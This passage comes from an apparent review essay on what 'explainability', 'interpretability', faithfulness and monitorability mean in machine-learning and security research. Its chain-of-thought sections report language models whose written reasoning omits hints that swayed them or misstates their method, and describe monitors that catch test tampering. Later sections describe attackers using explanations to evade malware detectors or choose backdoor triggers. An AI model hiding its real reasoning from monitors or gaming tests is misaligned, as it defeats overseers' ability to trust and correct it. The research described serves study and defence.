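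Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. This suggests that the animal swap did not change the answer directly through a trace of "8" in the "spider" direction, because both swaps should then have taken effect at the same depth. The researchers also tested whether the lens has a special connection with the model's reasoning. They built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and separated the part that lens words could express from the remainder. The expressible part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the lens values for the concept fixed.

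The experiment with foreign-language passages is a strong argument for causal tests. When a model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" regardless of the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to identify the passage's language. The swap also changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked to name a famous author in that language. But when the model was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. From the lens output alone, a reader could have wrongly concluded that "Spanish" mattered equally in all three tasks.

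The paper calls the lens approximate and incomplete, partly because it covers only concepts that a single token can name. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, the standard swap produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, though a Hugging Face blog post, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model.

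The spider result meets Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical definition, because the researchers tested the causal role of an intermediate representation. It would not meet the end-to-end version, because the swap does not show how the network gets from webs to spiders, or from spiders to eight.

### Reasons that a model writes out

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a problem step by step before answering. Anyone can read it without special tools, and many researchers treat it as a form of interpretability. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated them this way. The share was higher in some fields where errors are dangerous, including medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

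Barez and colleagues argue that such text is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They count stated reasons as faithful only if the reasons are sound, causally affect the answer and disclose the relevant causes. To test the causal condition, they suggest replacing a statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. Their definition is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which requires only that an explanation match the model's process. An accurate report of a model's arithmetic mistake could be faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but not under Barez and colleagues', because the reasoning was unsound.

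Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add something to the prompt that influences the model's answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions it. In one, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning, even when they justified a wrong answer in detail. In another experiment, the prompt stated an answer. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A separate study found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the set-up. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also found systematic underreporting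 of hints in more than 9,000 test cases.

Other evidence comes from written steps that cannot have produced the answer. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) with other calculations. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits. This was an explanation given on request after the fact, not a chain of thought, but the researchers needed mechanistic interpretability to find the discrepancy.

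Barez and colleagues think the main cause may be the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It computes many things in parallel, whereas a text can give only one account at a time. They admit that the evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply first released in December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint experiments count a chain of thought as unfaithful when it may only be incomplete. Any text describing a parallel computation must compress it, and so will leave things out. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to chains of thought that had failed the hint test, more than half passed in some models.

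The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Barez and colleagues also accept that a text can omit parts of the computation and still give enough insight for a particular task. Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. A doctor checking that a diagnosis fits the symptoms may not need a full account of the computation, but a doctor checking whether the model merely copied a colleague's note needs the kind of information that was missing from the models' explanations in the hint experiments.

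### Useful without being faithful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in July 2025, the same month as the paper by Barez and colleagues, proposed a use for chains of thought that does not require them to be complete explanations. An automated monitor would read a model's reasoning and flag signs of intended misbehaviour, so that the developer could block the action or investigate it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is an author of both papers. The two papers are compatible, since Korbak and colleagues agree that chains of thought are incomplete.

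Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. The stronger one applies to hard tasks. Within a Transformer, information passes from earlier layers to later ones, and a late result can return to the early layers only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, which acts as working memory. The weaker reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they do not have to. Neither reason guarantees that the text includes everything relevant or that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task does not need written reasoning, innocent-looking text is not strong evidence of safety.

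*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions. Suppose a language model reviews phone apps and passes one it should have blocked, and its reasoning mentions that the app's description told reviewers to approve it. The reasoning would be a poor explanation if it left out most of what went into the decision, but that remark would still be enough for a monitor whose job is to find out whether instructions inside an app influenced the review.

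Some omissions are harmless. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a later post by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow it. Conversely, a faithful text in French is useless to a monitor that cannot read French. Monitorability therefore requires less of the text than faithfulness does, but it also depends on the reader, so a faithful text is not always monitorable. The reader is usually another language model, so a system can be monitorable even if no person understands anything about it.

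Monitorability is also easier to measure. Guan and colleagues multiply two rates:

score = share of true cases that the monitor detects × share of other cases that it correctly clears

A monitor that detects 80% of true cases and correctly clears 95% of the others scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

The measurement needs cases in which the truth is known, which Guan and colleagues obtained in several ways. They set a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, so a model that passed every test must have tampered with something. They used mathematics problems that can be solved in only a few ways. They also planted hints, much as the faithfulness experiments did, but asked whether a monitor could tell that the hint affected the answer. They found most models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that saw only the chain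 of thought did significantly better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

The new term "monitorability" already has several meanings. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses it for intrinsic properties of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities, although the paper's score comes from running a particular monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) assumes a human reader and treats the result as a lower bound, because other monitors may extract more. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares an ideal monitor that reads the chain of thought with one that sees only the prompt. On that measure, a chain of thought that lets a monitor predict behaviour perfectly adds nothing if the monitor could have done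 so from the prompt alone.

### The words in system cards and model reports

Korbak and colleagues had urged developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. In April 2026 OpenAI promised to do so for its future frontier reasoning models, for as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It also added results to the existing cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the post announcing this, Guan and colleagues say they care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. They consider faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure.

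Other model reports have adopted OpenAI's tests. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds the model about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, despite its shorter chains of thought. In the title, "transparent" refers to what people can find out about a model's reasoning, which differs from its meaning in AI standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing standards for measuring monitorability in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The brief also presents monitoring as a way to stop treating advanced AI as a "black box", but a monitor's score is not enough to support that claim.

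The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a section on monitorability, in which the language models Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash perform equally well on the tests based on known solution routes. The report describes these tests as measuring the ability to identify "the complete steps taken by a model". In OpenAI's version, however, a monitor only needs to find evidence that the model followed one of the valid routes. A model could score well while leaving many steps unwritten, so the result does not show that Beam's chain of thought is complete.

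## What do security researchers mean by an explanation?

Security researchers most often want an explanation to help someone act on a warning. When a detection system raises an alert, an analyst has to decide whether it is real, what happened and what to do about it. The analyst may care how the system works only to the extent that it helps answer these questions.

In 2010 the network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions in working networks, although it had succeeded in other fields. One reason they gave was a "semantic gap" between a detector's finding that some activity is abnormal and a report that a network operator can act on. Suppose a detector has learned how much data each computer in an office usually sends, and it gives a high anomaly score to one that sent forty times its usual amount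 overnight. The score is correct, but the cause could be a thief or a new backup program. A feature attribution would point to the volume of data, but the analyst would still have to find out which program sent it and whether anyone had authorised that. Sommer and Paxson added that organisations differ in what they allow, so a university may accept an activity that a company forbids.

### Sentences made from weights

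Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, tried to give a readable reason for each alert. Drebin is an Android malware detector that works much like the invented one, but with about 545,000 features instead of three. It collects them from an app's code and from its manifest, the file in which the app declares what it needs. Each feature is a piece of text, such as the name of a permission, a function call or a network address, and is either present or absent. A training method called a linear support vector machine gives each feature a weight, choosing the weights that separate malicious from harmless apps by the widest margin. The calculation for a new app is then

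score = sum of the weights of all features found in the app

and Drebin flags the app if the score exceeds a threshold. Absent features add nothing, so a phone can do the sum quickly.

To explain an alert, Drebin picks the features that raised the score most and inserts each into a ready-made sentence for that type of feature. If one feature is camera use, the phone's owner reads "App uses hardware feature camera." The owner also sees a score for the detector's confidence and can judge whether they would expect the listed behaviour from the app.

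These sentences are feature attributions in words. They are faithful about the evidence they include, because they are based on the weights that Drebin added up, but they include only evidence against the app. Suppose the invented detector had a stricter threshold of −1.0 and explained its alerts in the same way. It would flag the signed app, which scores −0.5, and report the text messages and the unknown server. It would leave out the known publisher's signature, which an analyst would want to know about first when deciding whether the alert was false.

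Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, collected between 2010 and 2012. It detected 94% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless apps. An app counted as malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners had flagged it, so these figures partly measure agreement with those scanners, and they reflect the malware of that time. Arp and colleagues considered the false-alarm rate acceptable because the average American smartphone had only 41 apps in 2012. But if mistakes on different apps were independent, about one phone in three would have had at least one false alarm, and its owner would have needed a way to recognise it.

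They checked the explanations separately, on four well-known families of malware. For each family they averaged the features' contributions over all its members and compared the top five with what researchers already knew. Members of the FakeInstaller family, for instance, secretly send expensive text messages. Their top features were:

| Feature | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Function call for sending text messages | 1.12 |
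| Permission to send text messages | 0.84 |
| Declared use of telephone hardware | 0.57 |
| Another function call for sending text messages | 0.52 |
| Permission to read the phone's state | 0.50 |

The first four features all reflect the same behaviour, so the list, though correct, is less informative to an analyst than its length suggests. For the GoldDream family, the second feature was the address of the server that received the stolen data, which an analyst could block. For DroidKungFu, the feature with the highest weight (2.02) was "SIG_STR", the name of an event that triggers the malware's background service. The name would mean little to anyone who did not already know the family.

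The comparison shows that Drebin's features matched known malware, but not that its sentences helped anyone, since none of the paper's experiments measured people's decisions. Arp and colleagues report that most of the falsely flagged apps also sent text messages and accessed sensitive data, and they suggest that the explanation can help a user decide whether an app needs to do so. But Drebin could produce almost the same sentences for a harmless messaging app and a FakeInstaller app. The user still has to know what the app is for, so part of the semantic gap remains.

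### An explanation method for compiled code

Drebin's explanations depend on having one readable weight per feature, which a neural network lacks. Researchers who wanted to explain neural detectors could use a general post hoc method such as LIME, which makes many small changes to one input, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted sum to them as a local surrogate for the model. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argued in *LEMNA* that such methods were designed for other tasks, such as image analysis, and that security data often violates their main assumptions, so that the explanations match the model poorly.

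One such assumption is that a weighted sum can describe the model's behaviour near the input. Suppose a detector adds 3 to an app's score if the app both reads the owner's contacts and contacts an unknown server, and adds nothing otherwise. The best-fitting weighted sum over the four possible combinations gives each feature a weight of 1.5:

| Reads contacts | Unknown server | Detector adds | Weighted sum predicts |
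|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3 | 2.25 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.75 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.75 |
| no | no | 0 | −0.75 |

An analyst who trusted the weights would conclude that reading contacts is suspicious on its own, although this detector penalises only the combination. Compiled programs contain many such dependencies, because the meaning of one byte depends on the bytes around it.

LEMNA also fits a simple model around a single input. According to an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it differs in that its simple model allows features to depend on each other and the boundary between two results to curve. Guo and colleagues tried it on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions begin in a compiled program. They reported much higher fidelity than existing methods, using "fidelity" for what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. They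 demonstrated uses for developers, who could check what a model had learned, trace its mistakes and correct some of them automatically. A faithful explanation of this kind may be very useful to a developer but still not show an analyst what happened on the network.

### Who receives the explanation, and why

Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) centered their review of the field, *SoK*, on who receives an explanation. "SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, security researchers' term for a survey that organizes a scattered literature. They searched scientific databases and the proceedings of security conferences for peer-reviewed work since 2014, and added some older papers that explained their models without using the term "explainable AI". Seven researchers collected the papers, and at least two of them read each one independently. They reviewed more than 300 papers and selected 75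 to represent the different problems. Their percentages therefore describe the selected papers, which may differ from the field as a whole.

They divided the work by recipient and purpose:

| Recipient | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model user, such as an analyst, software developer or phone owner | Make a decision with the model's help | Show an analyst the features behind an intrusion alert |
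| Model designer | Check the model | Find out whether a detector relies on an accident of its training data |
| Model designer | Check the explanations | Plant a known trigger in the data and see whether the explanation finds it |
| Adversary | Attack the model | Learn which bytes of a malicious file to change so that it escapes detection |

Most of the work (58%) aimed to help model users. Only 22.3% aimed to help model designers, which Nadeem and colleagues consider too little because designers have to make sure that both the model and its explanations withstand attack.

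Recipients of an explanation can need different things from the same technique. Two of the papers highlight the lines of code that a network classifies as vulnerable, one to show programmers why the network flagged their code and the other to let the network's designers check that it relies on the right lines. Nadeem and colleagues found six papers that treated user and designer as one person, including LEMNA. They suspect that such tools will be harder to put into practice, because users and designers often work in different departments or even different companies. Seventeen papers did not specify a recipient at all.

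In their survey, Nadeem and colleagues also observe that researchers use "explainable AI", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning" interchangeably, as they do "explicable", "accountable", "transparent" and "understandable". They accept the loose usage when naming the field but are strict about models. In their view, an opaque model cannot be interpretable, so they reclassified several papers that claimed interpretability for a post hoc explanation of a neural network. They also don't accept a model as interpretable because of its type alone. One paper replaced its feature names with integers, which they say made a readable model opaque. They questioned the claim that another model, a decision tree, was interpretable by default, because the tree appeared to have no size limit.

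### Explanations of the attack

Some work in the survey uses models mainly to explain attacks. Nadeem and colleagues describe one of their own systems, which learns from large numbers of intrusion alerts how attackers moved from step to step. It draws these steps as a set of graphs, and an analyst can pick one and investigate the alerts behind it. In another project, researchers recorded the traffic of a botnet, a group of computers under a criminal's control, and used it to learn a diagram of the commands the computers exchanged. The diagram is a readable model, but people read it to understand the botnet.

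The survey classifies some of this work as "reverse engineering", which people use to learn about the data, and separates it from surrogates, which are meant to explain another model. Reverse engineering fits Murdoch and colleagues' definition of interpretation as extracting knowledge about relationships in data. It is also closer to Sommer and Paxson's operational report than feature attribution is, because a graph of an attacker's steps describes what happened. The graph can still be wrong if the model has linked unrelated alerts, so an analyst needs some reason to trust the model as well as a clear picture of the attack.

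An explanation can even be used to fix a vulnerability. One system in the survey detects a vulnerable piece of code, finds the most similar piece that it classifies as safe, and uses the difference between them, a counterfactual explanation, as a patch. The patch may not remove the vulnerability, since the model may also be wrong about the safe code.

### Six criteria for judging an explanation

A designer who has to choose among explanation methods needs a way to compare them. Nadeem and colleagues recommend starting from the criteria of two groups, Warnecke and colleagues (2020) and Ganz and colleagues (2021), who tested post hoc methods on security tasks. Each of the six criteria can be given a measure:

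| Criterion | Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | The explanation names the features that the model relied on | How far the model's score falls when the top features are removed |
| Sparsity | A few features carry most of the explanation | Share of features whose relevance is close to zero |
| Completeness | The method works for every possible input | Share of inputs for which it gives a usable result |
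| Stability | Repeated runs give the same reasons | Overlap between the top features from different runs |
| Efficiency | The explanation arrives without delaying the work | Computing time per explanation |
| Robustness | An attacker cannot separate the explanation from the decision | Change in the explanation under attack while the decision stays the same |

Descriptive accuracy is an erasure test that measures the change in the score, not only whether the decision changes, so it avoids the wrong result that a test based on the decision alone could give for the unsigned app. "Completeness" is easy to misread, because a method that is complete in this sense may still leave a great deal out of each explanation.

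Several of the criteria reflect how analysts work. An analyst with 500 alerts to review would wait more than eight hours if each explanation took a minute. Stability matters because some methods, including LIME, change the input at random, so two analysts who ask about the same alert could receive different explanations. The criteria can also conflict. A list of two features is easier to read than a list of twenty, but it may omit something the model relied on.

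None of the six criteria requires anyone to read an explanation, and Nadeem and colleagues criticise both sets for neglecting usability. An explanation can be accurate, short, stable and fast, yet include a feature the analyst has never heard of. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, tests of these criteria are functionally grounded, and such tests need support from earlier experiments with people.

### What analysts make of explanations

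Such experiments were rare. Only 14% of the papers that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed included a user study, and the median study had eight participants. The usual reason was that analysts' time is expensive. Some researchers presented examples of successful explanations instead. Nadeem and colleagues warn against this because researchers can choose examples that make their method look good.

A test with eight analysts can show that a screen is confusing, but it is too small to settle which of two similar tools is better. If the analysts had no preference and each chose at random, there would still be a 36% chance that five or more would pick the first tool.

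The individual results are mixed. Sopan and colleagues built a dashboard that showed analysts why a model had raised an alert by listing important features and an approximate path through the model's decisions. The analysts found the path generally helpful. Another system let malware analysts explore the individual paths of a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is readable, but Nadeem and colleagues doubt that looking through about 100 of them at once makes the model any easier to understand. They also note that analysts could need a full day to get used to a fairly simple tool that plotted errors and listed the strongest anomalies.

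These findings concern how explanations fit into analysts' work. Some analysts are contractually required to review every alert, so they can't use a system that silently discards the harmless ones. An explanation that lets them dismiss a false alarm in seconds would help, as long as it doesn't also lead them to dismiss real attacks. A test of explanations for analysts therefore has to measure both the time saved and the attacks missed. Asking analysts whether they liked the display would not reveal the missed attacks.

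### Finding out that a detector had learned the date

Explanations are more clearly useful to designers, as Nadeem and colleagues show with a detector of malicious network traffic. They trained a model on CTU-13, a public collection of harmless traffic and traffic from computers that researchers had deliberately infected. The model combined many small decision trees and was too complex for a person to read. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on malicious and harmless connections, was 86.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

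They then computed Shapley values with SHAP, a widely used family of methods, and found that the model relied heavily on a connection's start time and its source port, a number that the operating system usually assigns arbitrarily. Both features worked only because of how the data had been collected. The infected computers had used a small set of ports, and the start time indicated when a recording was made. When the researchers moved the start of one harmless connection back four weeks, the model went from classifying it as malicious with 65% probability to classifying it as harmless with 94% probability.

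Without the two features, the complex model's balanced accuracy fell to 74.4%. The same change took a small, readable decision tree from 83.6% to 58.1%. Nadeem and colleagues count this as an improvement, because the models would not have achieved the higher figures on a real network. Anyone could also have spotted the problem by reading the tree, since start time and source port appeared in its nine nodes. A designer with the tree therefore did not strictly need a post hoc explanation, but someone with only the complex model would have no other option.

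Explanations were less informative about individual mistakes. The model classified one malicious connection as harmless mainly because it used port 3389, which belongs to a remote-access service that criminals often attack. An analyst would expect that port to look suspicious. Only the training data explained the result, because in CTU-13 mostly harmless computers used the port. The attribution matched the model's behaviour, and the error came from what the model had learned.

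SHAP and LIME also disagreed. For one false alarm, the connection's state had the largest contribution under SHAP (0.23) but almost none under LIME (0.01). Over 140 connections, the disagreement rate between their top three features was 25.5%. Nadeem and colleagues take this as a sign of a mismatch between the model and its explanations, but disagreement alone doesn't show that. Two correct methods can measure different things, as the plain products and Shapley values do for the invented detector. Still, an analyst who sees only one of the lists may investigate the wrong feature.

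They also tried LEMNA, but left it out of the detailed analysis because it revealed much less than SHAP or LIME about what separated malicious from harmless traffic. The test used one data set and a different type of model from those Guo and colleagues had in mind. The result suggests that a method made for compiled code may not suit every security task.

### When the reader is an attacker

Most research on explanation assumes that the reader should understand the system as well as possible. In security, a reader may want to defeat the system. Nadeem and colleagues cite a study that used feature attribution to find a few bytes in a malicious file's header. Changing those bytes was enough to get the file past a detector. In another study, attackers used SHAP to choose a hidden trigger and planted it in a malware detector's training data. Their attack succeeded up to three times as often as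 one whose trigger was chosen without explanations.

Attackers can also target the explanation itself. With small changes to an input, they can alter either the explanation or the decision while leaving the other unchanged. A malware author might use this to evade a detector while hiding the features that made the evasion possible. An investigator who later asked for an explanation would then examine the wrong features.

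Withholding explanations would not always hinder attackers. Drebin's designers sent the trained model to each phone, so an attacker who extracted it could read all the weights without any explanations. When a model stays on a company's server, each explanation may reveal something new about it. Nadeem and colleagues found almost no work on explanations that inform users without helping attackers, and they note that some researchers offered explanations to legitimate users without considering who else might see them.

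### "Show your working"

Other people may need an account of a decision long after the alert. According to Nadeem and colleagues, courts do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it relates to the case. The ETSI specification, which addresses this kind of need, defines explicability as the "property of an action to be able to be accounted for or understood". Because of the "or", a full account of an action might satisfy the definition even if few people could understand how the system reached its decision.

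ETSI treats "explicability" and "explainability" as interchangeable but prefers "explicability" because it is more common in British English. It also quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, whose definition of explainability concerns a system instead of an action. ETSI says that, in "very crude terms", explicability means being able to "show your working", as a pupil does in a mathematics exam. Combined with transparency, which here means having no hidden parts, it is supposed to assure people that nothing has been left out.

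The specification divides explicability into two kinds. Static explicability is a matter of documentation. A lay person should be able to read it and gain a reasonable understanding of the main data flows and processing steps. For the invented malware detector, the documentation might look like this:

| Element | Status | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system and role of AI | mandatory | Warns phone owners about likely malware; AI gives each app a score |
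| Sources of data and how they are verified | mandatory | Apps from two stores, checked against the stores' own records |
| Purpose of each source | mandatory | Examples of harmless and malicious apps for training |
| Methods for judging data quality | strongly recommended | Analysts rechecked a sample of the labels |
| Party liable for corrections and maintenance | mandatory | The company that runs the detector |

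ETSI illustrates the idea with a garden camera that recognises animals. A lay person who has read the documentation knows what the camera is for and where its training pictures came from. They can then test it by leading a dog past it and checking that it reports a dog. If the developers later add an analysis of how animals walk, they have to update the documentation.

The table for the invented detector contains no weights, so it could stay the same if a neural network replaced the weighted sum. It would not show why the detector flagged a particular app, but it would let a reader ask why the company had chosen those two stores. An attribution for a single app would not raise that question, even though the answer could reveal a bias in every score.

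### Evidence of what a system did

Run-time explicability concerns the system in operation and requires static explicability. ETSI defines run-time explicability as a service that collects, maintains, makes available and validates "irrefutable evidence" about an action's purpose and the data that contributed to it. People can use this evidence to judge whether the action was valid at the time. Designers also have to explain what happens to data between its collection and its use, and what determines changes in the model's weighting of data.

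The documentation must specify which events the system logs, and each entry must contain enough to identify what triggered the event. The service does not have to store a detailed record of every decision, because doing so could overload a fast system. Designers must also publish the system's expected accuracy, and ETSI recommends measuring it by precision and recall. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the system finds. In one example, a picture contains twelve dogs and ten cats. A system labels eight of the animals as dogs and is right about five, so its precision is 5/8 and its recall is 5/12. An investigator can use these figures to judge how much to trust the system's report of a dog.

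One aim of this is to stop an AI component from denying that it took part in an action or received another component's output. Security engineers call a similar guarantee non-repudiation. A digitally signed receipt, for example, makes it hard for the recipient of a message to claim that it never arrived. ETSI acknowledges that its description is "very close" to non-repudiation. It avoids the term because its service is meant to explain actions, whereas non-repudiation is meant to resolve disputes, though much of the same evidence would serve both purposes.

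The specification mentions attribution and similar methods only briefly, as academic research that complements its own approach. How little the two have in common is clear from what each could say about the unsigned app:

| Account | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Text messages +2.0, unknown server +1.5, signature 0 |
| Drebin's kind of sentence | The app sends text messages and communicates with an unknown server |
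| ETSI's kind of record | At 09:14 UTC, version 4.2 of the detector, running on server 7, flagged this exact file; the operator is responsible for appeals |

The attribution shows an analyst which features to investigate, but not which version made the decision or who has to correct a mistake. The record contains those facts, but it would barely help an analyst who has a minute to decide whether the app is dangerous. Any model, from a neural network that nobody can read to an intrinsically interpretable one, could have a perfect record or none at all.

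The record can make a later attribution possible. If the operator has kept version 4.2 and the file, an investigator can rerun the detector and calculate what each feature contributed, even after several rounds of retraining. Good logs can establish beyond reasonable dispute that this version flagged this file, but an attribution is harder to establish because it also depends on the method that produced it.

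ETSI also considers whether openness makes a system easier to attack. It appeals to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The comparison is imperfect because a malware detector has no obvious equivalent of the key. Anyone who knows the invented detector's weights can calculate how to get an app past it. ETSI concedes that researchers are still studying how to make a system explicable without exposing its model to theft.

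## Why do the same words mean different things in the two fields?

Machine-learning researchers and security researchers usually write explanations for different people, and their vocabulary comes from different traditions. Security researchers also have to plan for readers who want to defeat the system.

### Different people want different explanations

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, argue that people disagree about "explainable" and "interpretable" because they belong to different communities, each with its own reasons for wanting an explanation. They describe four:

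| Community | Main reason for wanting explanations | Words its members use |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, who build AI applications | To test, debug and improve their systems | "explainability" and "interpretability" |
| Theorists, who study how AI works, especially deep neural networks | To advance the theory | mostly "interpretability" |
| Ethicists, including policymakers, lawyers and journalists | To check that systems are fair and that someone answers for them | both words, and also "intelligibility" and "legibility" |
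| Users, including people whom the system's outputs affect | To decide whether to act on an output, or to justify having done so | few of them write about the subject |

Users include more than the people who operate a system. If an insurance company uses AI to decide whom to insure, the employee who runs the tool, the company's director and the clients are all users. One person can also belong to several communities. A criminologist who builds a prediction tool for her own research is both a developer and a user, and she may also worry about its effects on society, as an ethicist would.

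Preece and colleagues connect these motives to software engineers' distinction between verification, or "building the system right", and validation, or "building the right system". Developers and theorists lean towards verification, so they want explanations that come from the model's inner workings. Users and ethicists care more about what the system does, and a post hoc explanation often suits them better. Preece and colleagues admit that they may be overgeneralising about these groups. The developer of the invented malware detector, for example, would want to see the three weights and check that the program adds them correctly. A phone's owner might learn more from seeing two known malicious apps that resemble the flagged one.

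One proposal is a single explanation with several layers, which could serve everyone. For a system that identifies wildlife in photographs, one layer could highlight the parts of the image behind the label "gorilla". Another could name the gorilla features those parts show. A third could show examples of people the system correctly did not label as gorillas, which is the assurance an ethicist would look for.

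*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a draft technical specification from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, also traces the field's "terminological inconsistency" to the many communities working in it. Preece and colleagues quote a British parliamentary report on AI whose expert witnesses used the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability, sometimes interchangeably. The committee chose a fourth term, "intelligibility", for the whole subject. In AI ethics, explicability is the name of a principle, but Cheon (2025) considers it still unresolved to whom AI should be explicable and what kind of explanation they should get.

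Audience cannot be the whole cause, however. Preece and colleagues consider themselves members of several of these communities, but they did not survey how people in each one use the words. Lipton and Rudin could both count as theorists in their scheme, yet they define interpretability differently. People's motives explain why they want different things from an explanation better than why they chose particular words for those things.

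The scheme helps explain why so many definitions leave out the recipient of the explanation. Users contribute little to the literature, so the people who write the definitions seldom depend on the explanations. Preece and colleagues think this endangers the whole field. They predict that if AI suffers another "winter" (a collapse in investment like the one that followed the 1980s), the most likely cause will be a failure to satisfy users.

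### Where the two names came from

Explanation became an issue in AI in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when researchers were building expert systems. These programs applied hand-written rules to problems that normally needed a human specialist, such as medical diagnosis. Preece and colleagues say that developers needed explanations to test the systems, and that users needed them before they would trust the advice.

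The rules consisted of readable symbols, so a program could list the ones it had used. This list, called a reasoning trace, was often too complex even for developers to follow. Users understood little of it because specialists in the subject did not recognise the program's way of reasoning. Researchers later reorganised the rules to resemble human reasoning more closely, but by then the boom in expert systems was nearly over.

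Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, mention two of these programs, MYCIN and NEOMYCIN, and note that nobody had clearly defined what counted as an explanation. They quote a 1999 definition of an explanation as a declaration of the meaning of words, actions or motives, made to clear up a misunderstanding or settle a difference. In this sense, a system gives an explanation to a person who is puzzled or disagrees. A reasoning trace fits the definition poorly unless that person is the system's designer, and Rosenfeld and Richardson think traces are best suited to debugging.

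Neural networks can't be explained this way because they have no readable rules to list. Preece and colleagues report that "interpretability" had become the more common term by 2018, and they think it emphasizes people's ability to make sense of a machine-learned model. "Explainable" was still associated with a system that gives reasons.

Rosenfeld and Richardson document the resulting split between AI researchers and machine-learning researchers. AI researchers tend to say "explainable AI" and to consider the whole system, which may not involve machine learning at all. Some of them work on planning programs, which choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and avoid deep learning because they think it is still far from explainable. Machine-learning researchers tend to say "interpretability" and to study how a learned model makes its decisions. But when Rosenfeld and Richardson compared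 the papers, they found no technical difference between an "interpretable" system and an "explainable" one. The choice of word may therefore reflect the author's background more than the system.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave the older name new prominence by calling its programme Explainable Artificial Intelligence, or XAI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the aim as AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. Gunning's programme update of November 2017, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions a user might ask, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" The programme put these questions under one heading, although they call for quite different answers. For the invented detector, the contributions of the three features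 would answer the first question, test results would answer the second, and instructions for the user would answer the third.

The DARPA programme's vocabulary then spread to security. In *Explainable Security*, Viganò and Magazzeni (2018) modelled their proposal for a new research field on the programme and adapted its name. ETSI also describes the programme's goals as aligned with its own work on explicability.

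Miller's survey brought in another tradition, the social sciences. He reviewed more than 250 publications because he thought most AI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. In his view, the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it would help a lay person. He repeats the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" to describe this problem.

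Miller found that explanations are contrastive and selective, and that people find causes more helpful than probabilities. A phone owner told that 90% of apps like this one are harmful will probably still want to know what makes them harmful. He also found that explanations are social, in that people fit them to what they think the other person already believes. On this account, a list of contributions is at best a starting point for an explanation, because somebody still has to choose which contributions matter to the person asking.

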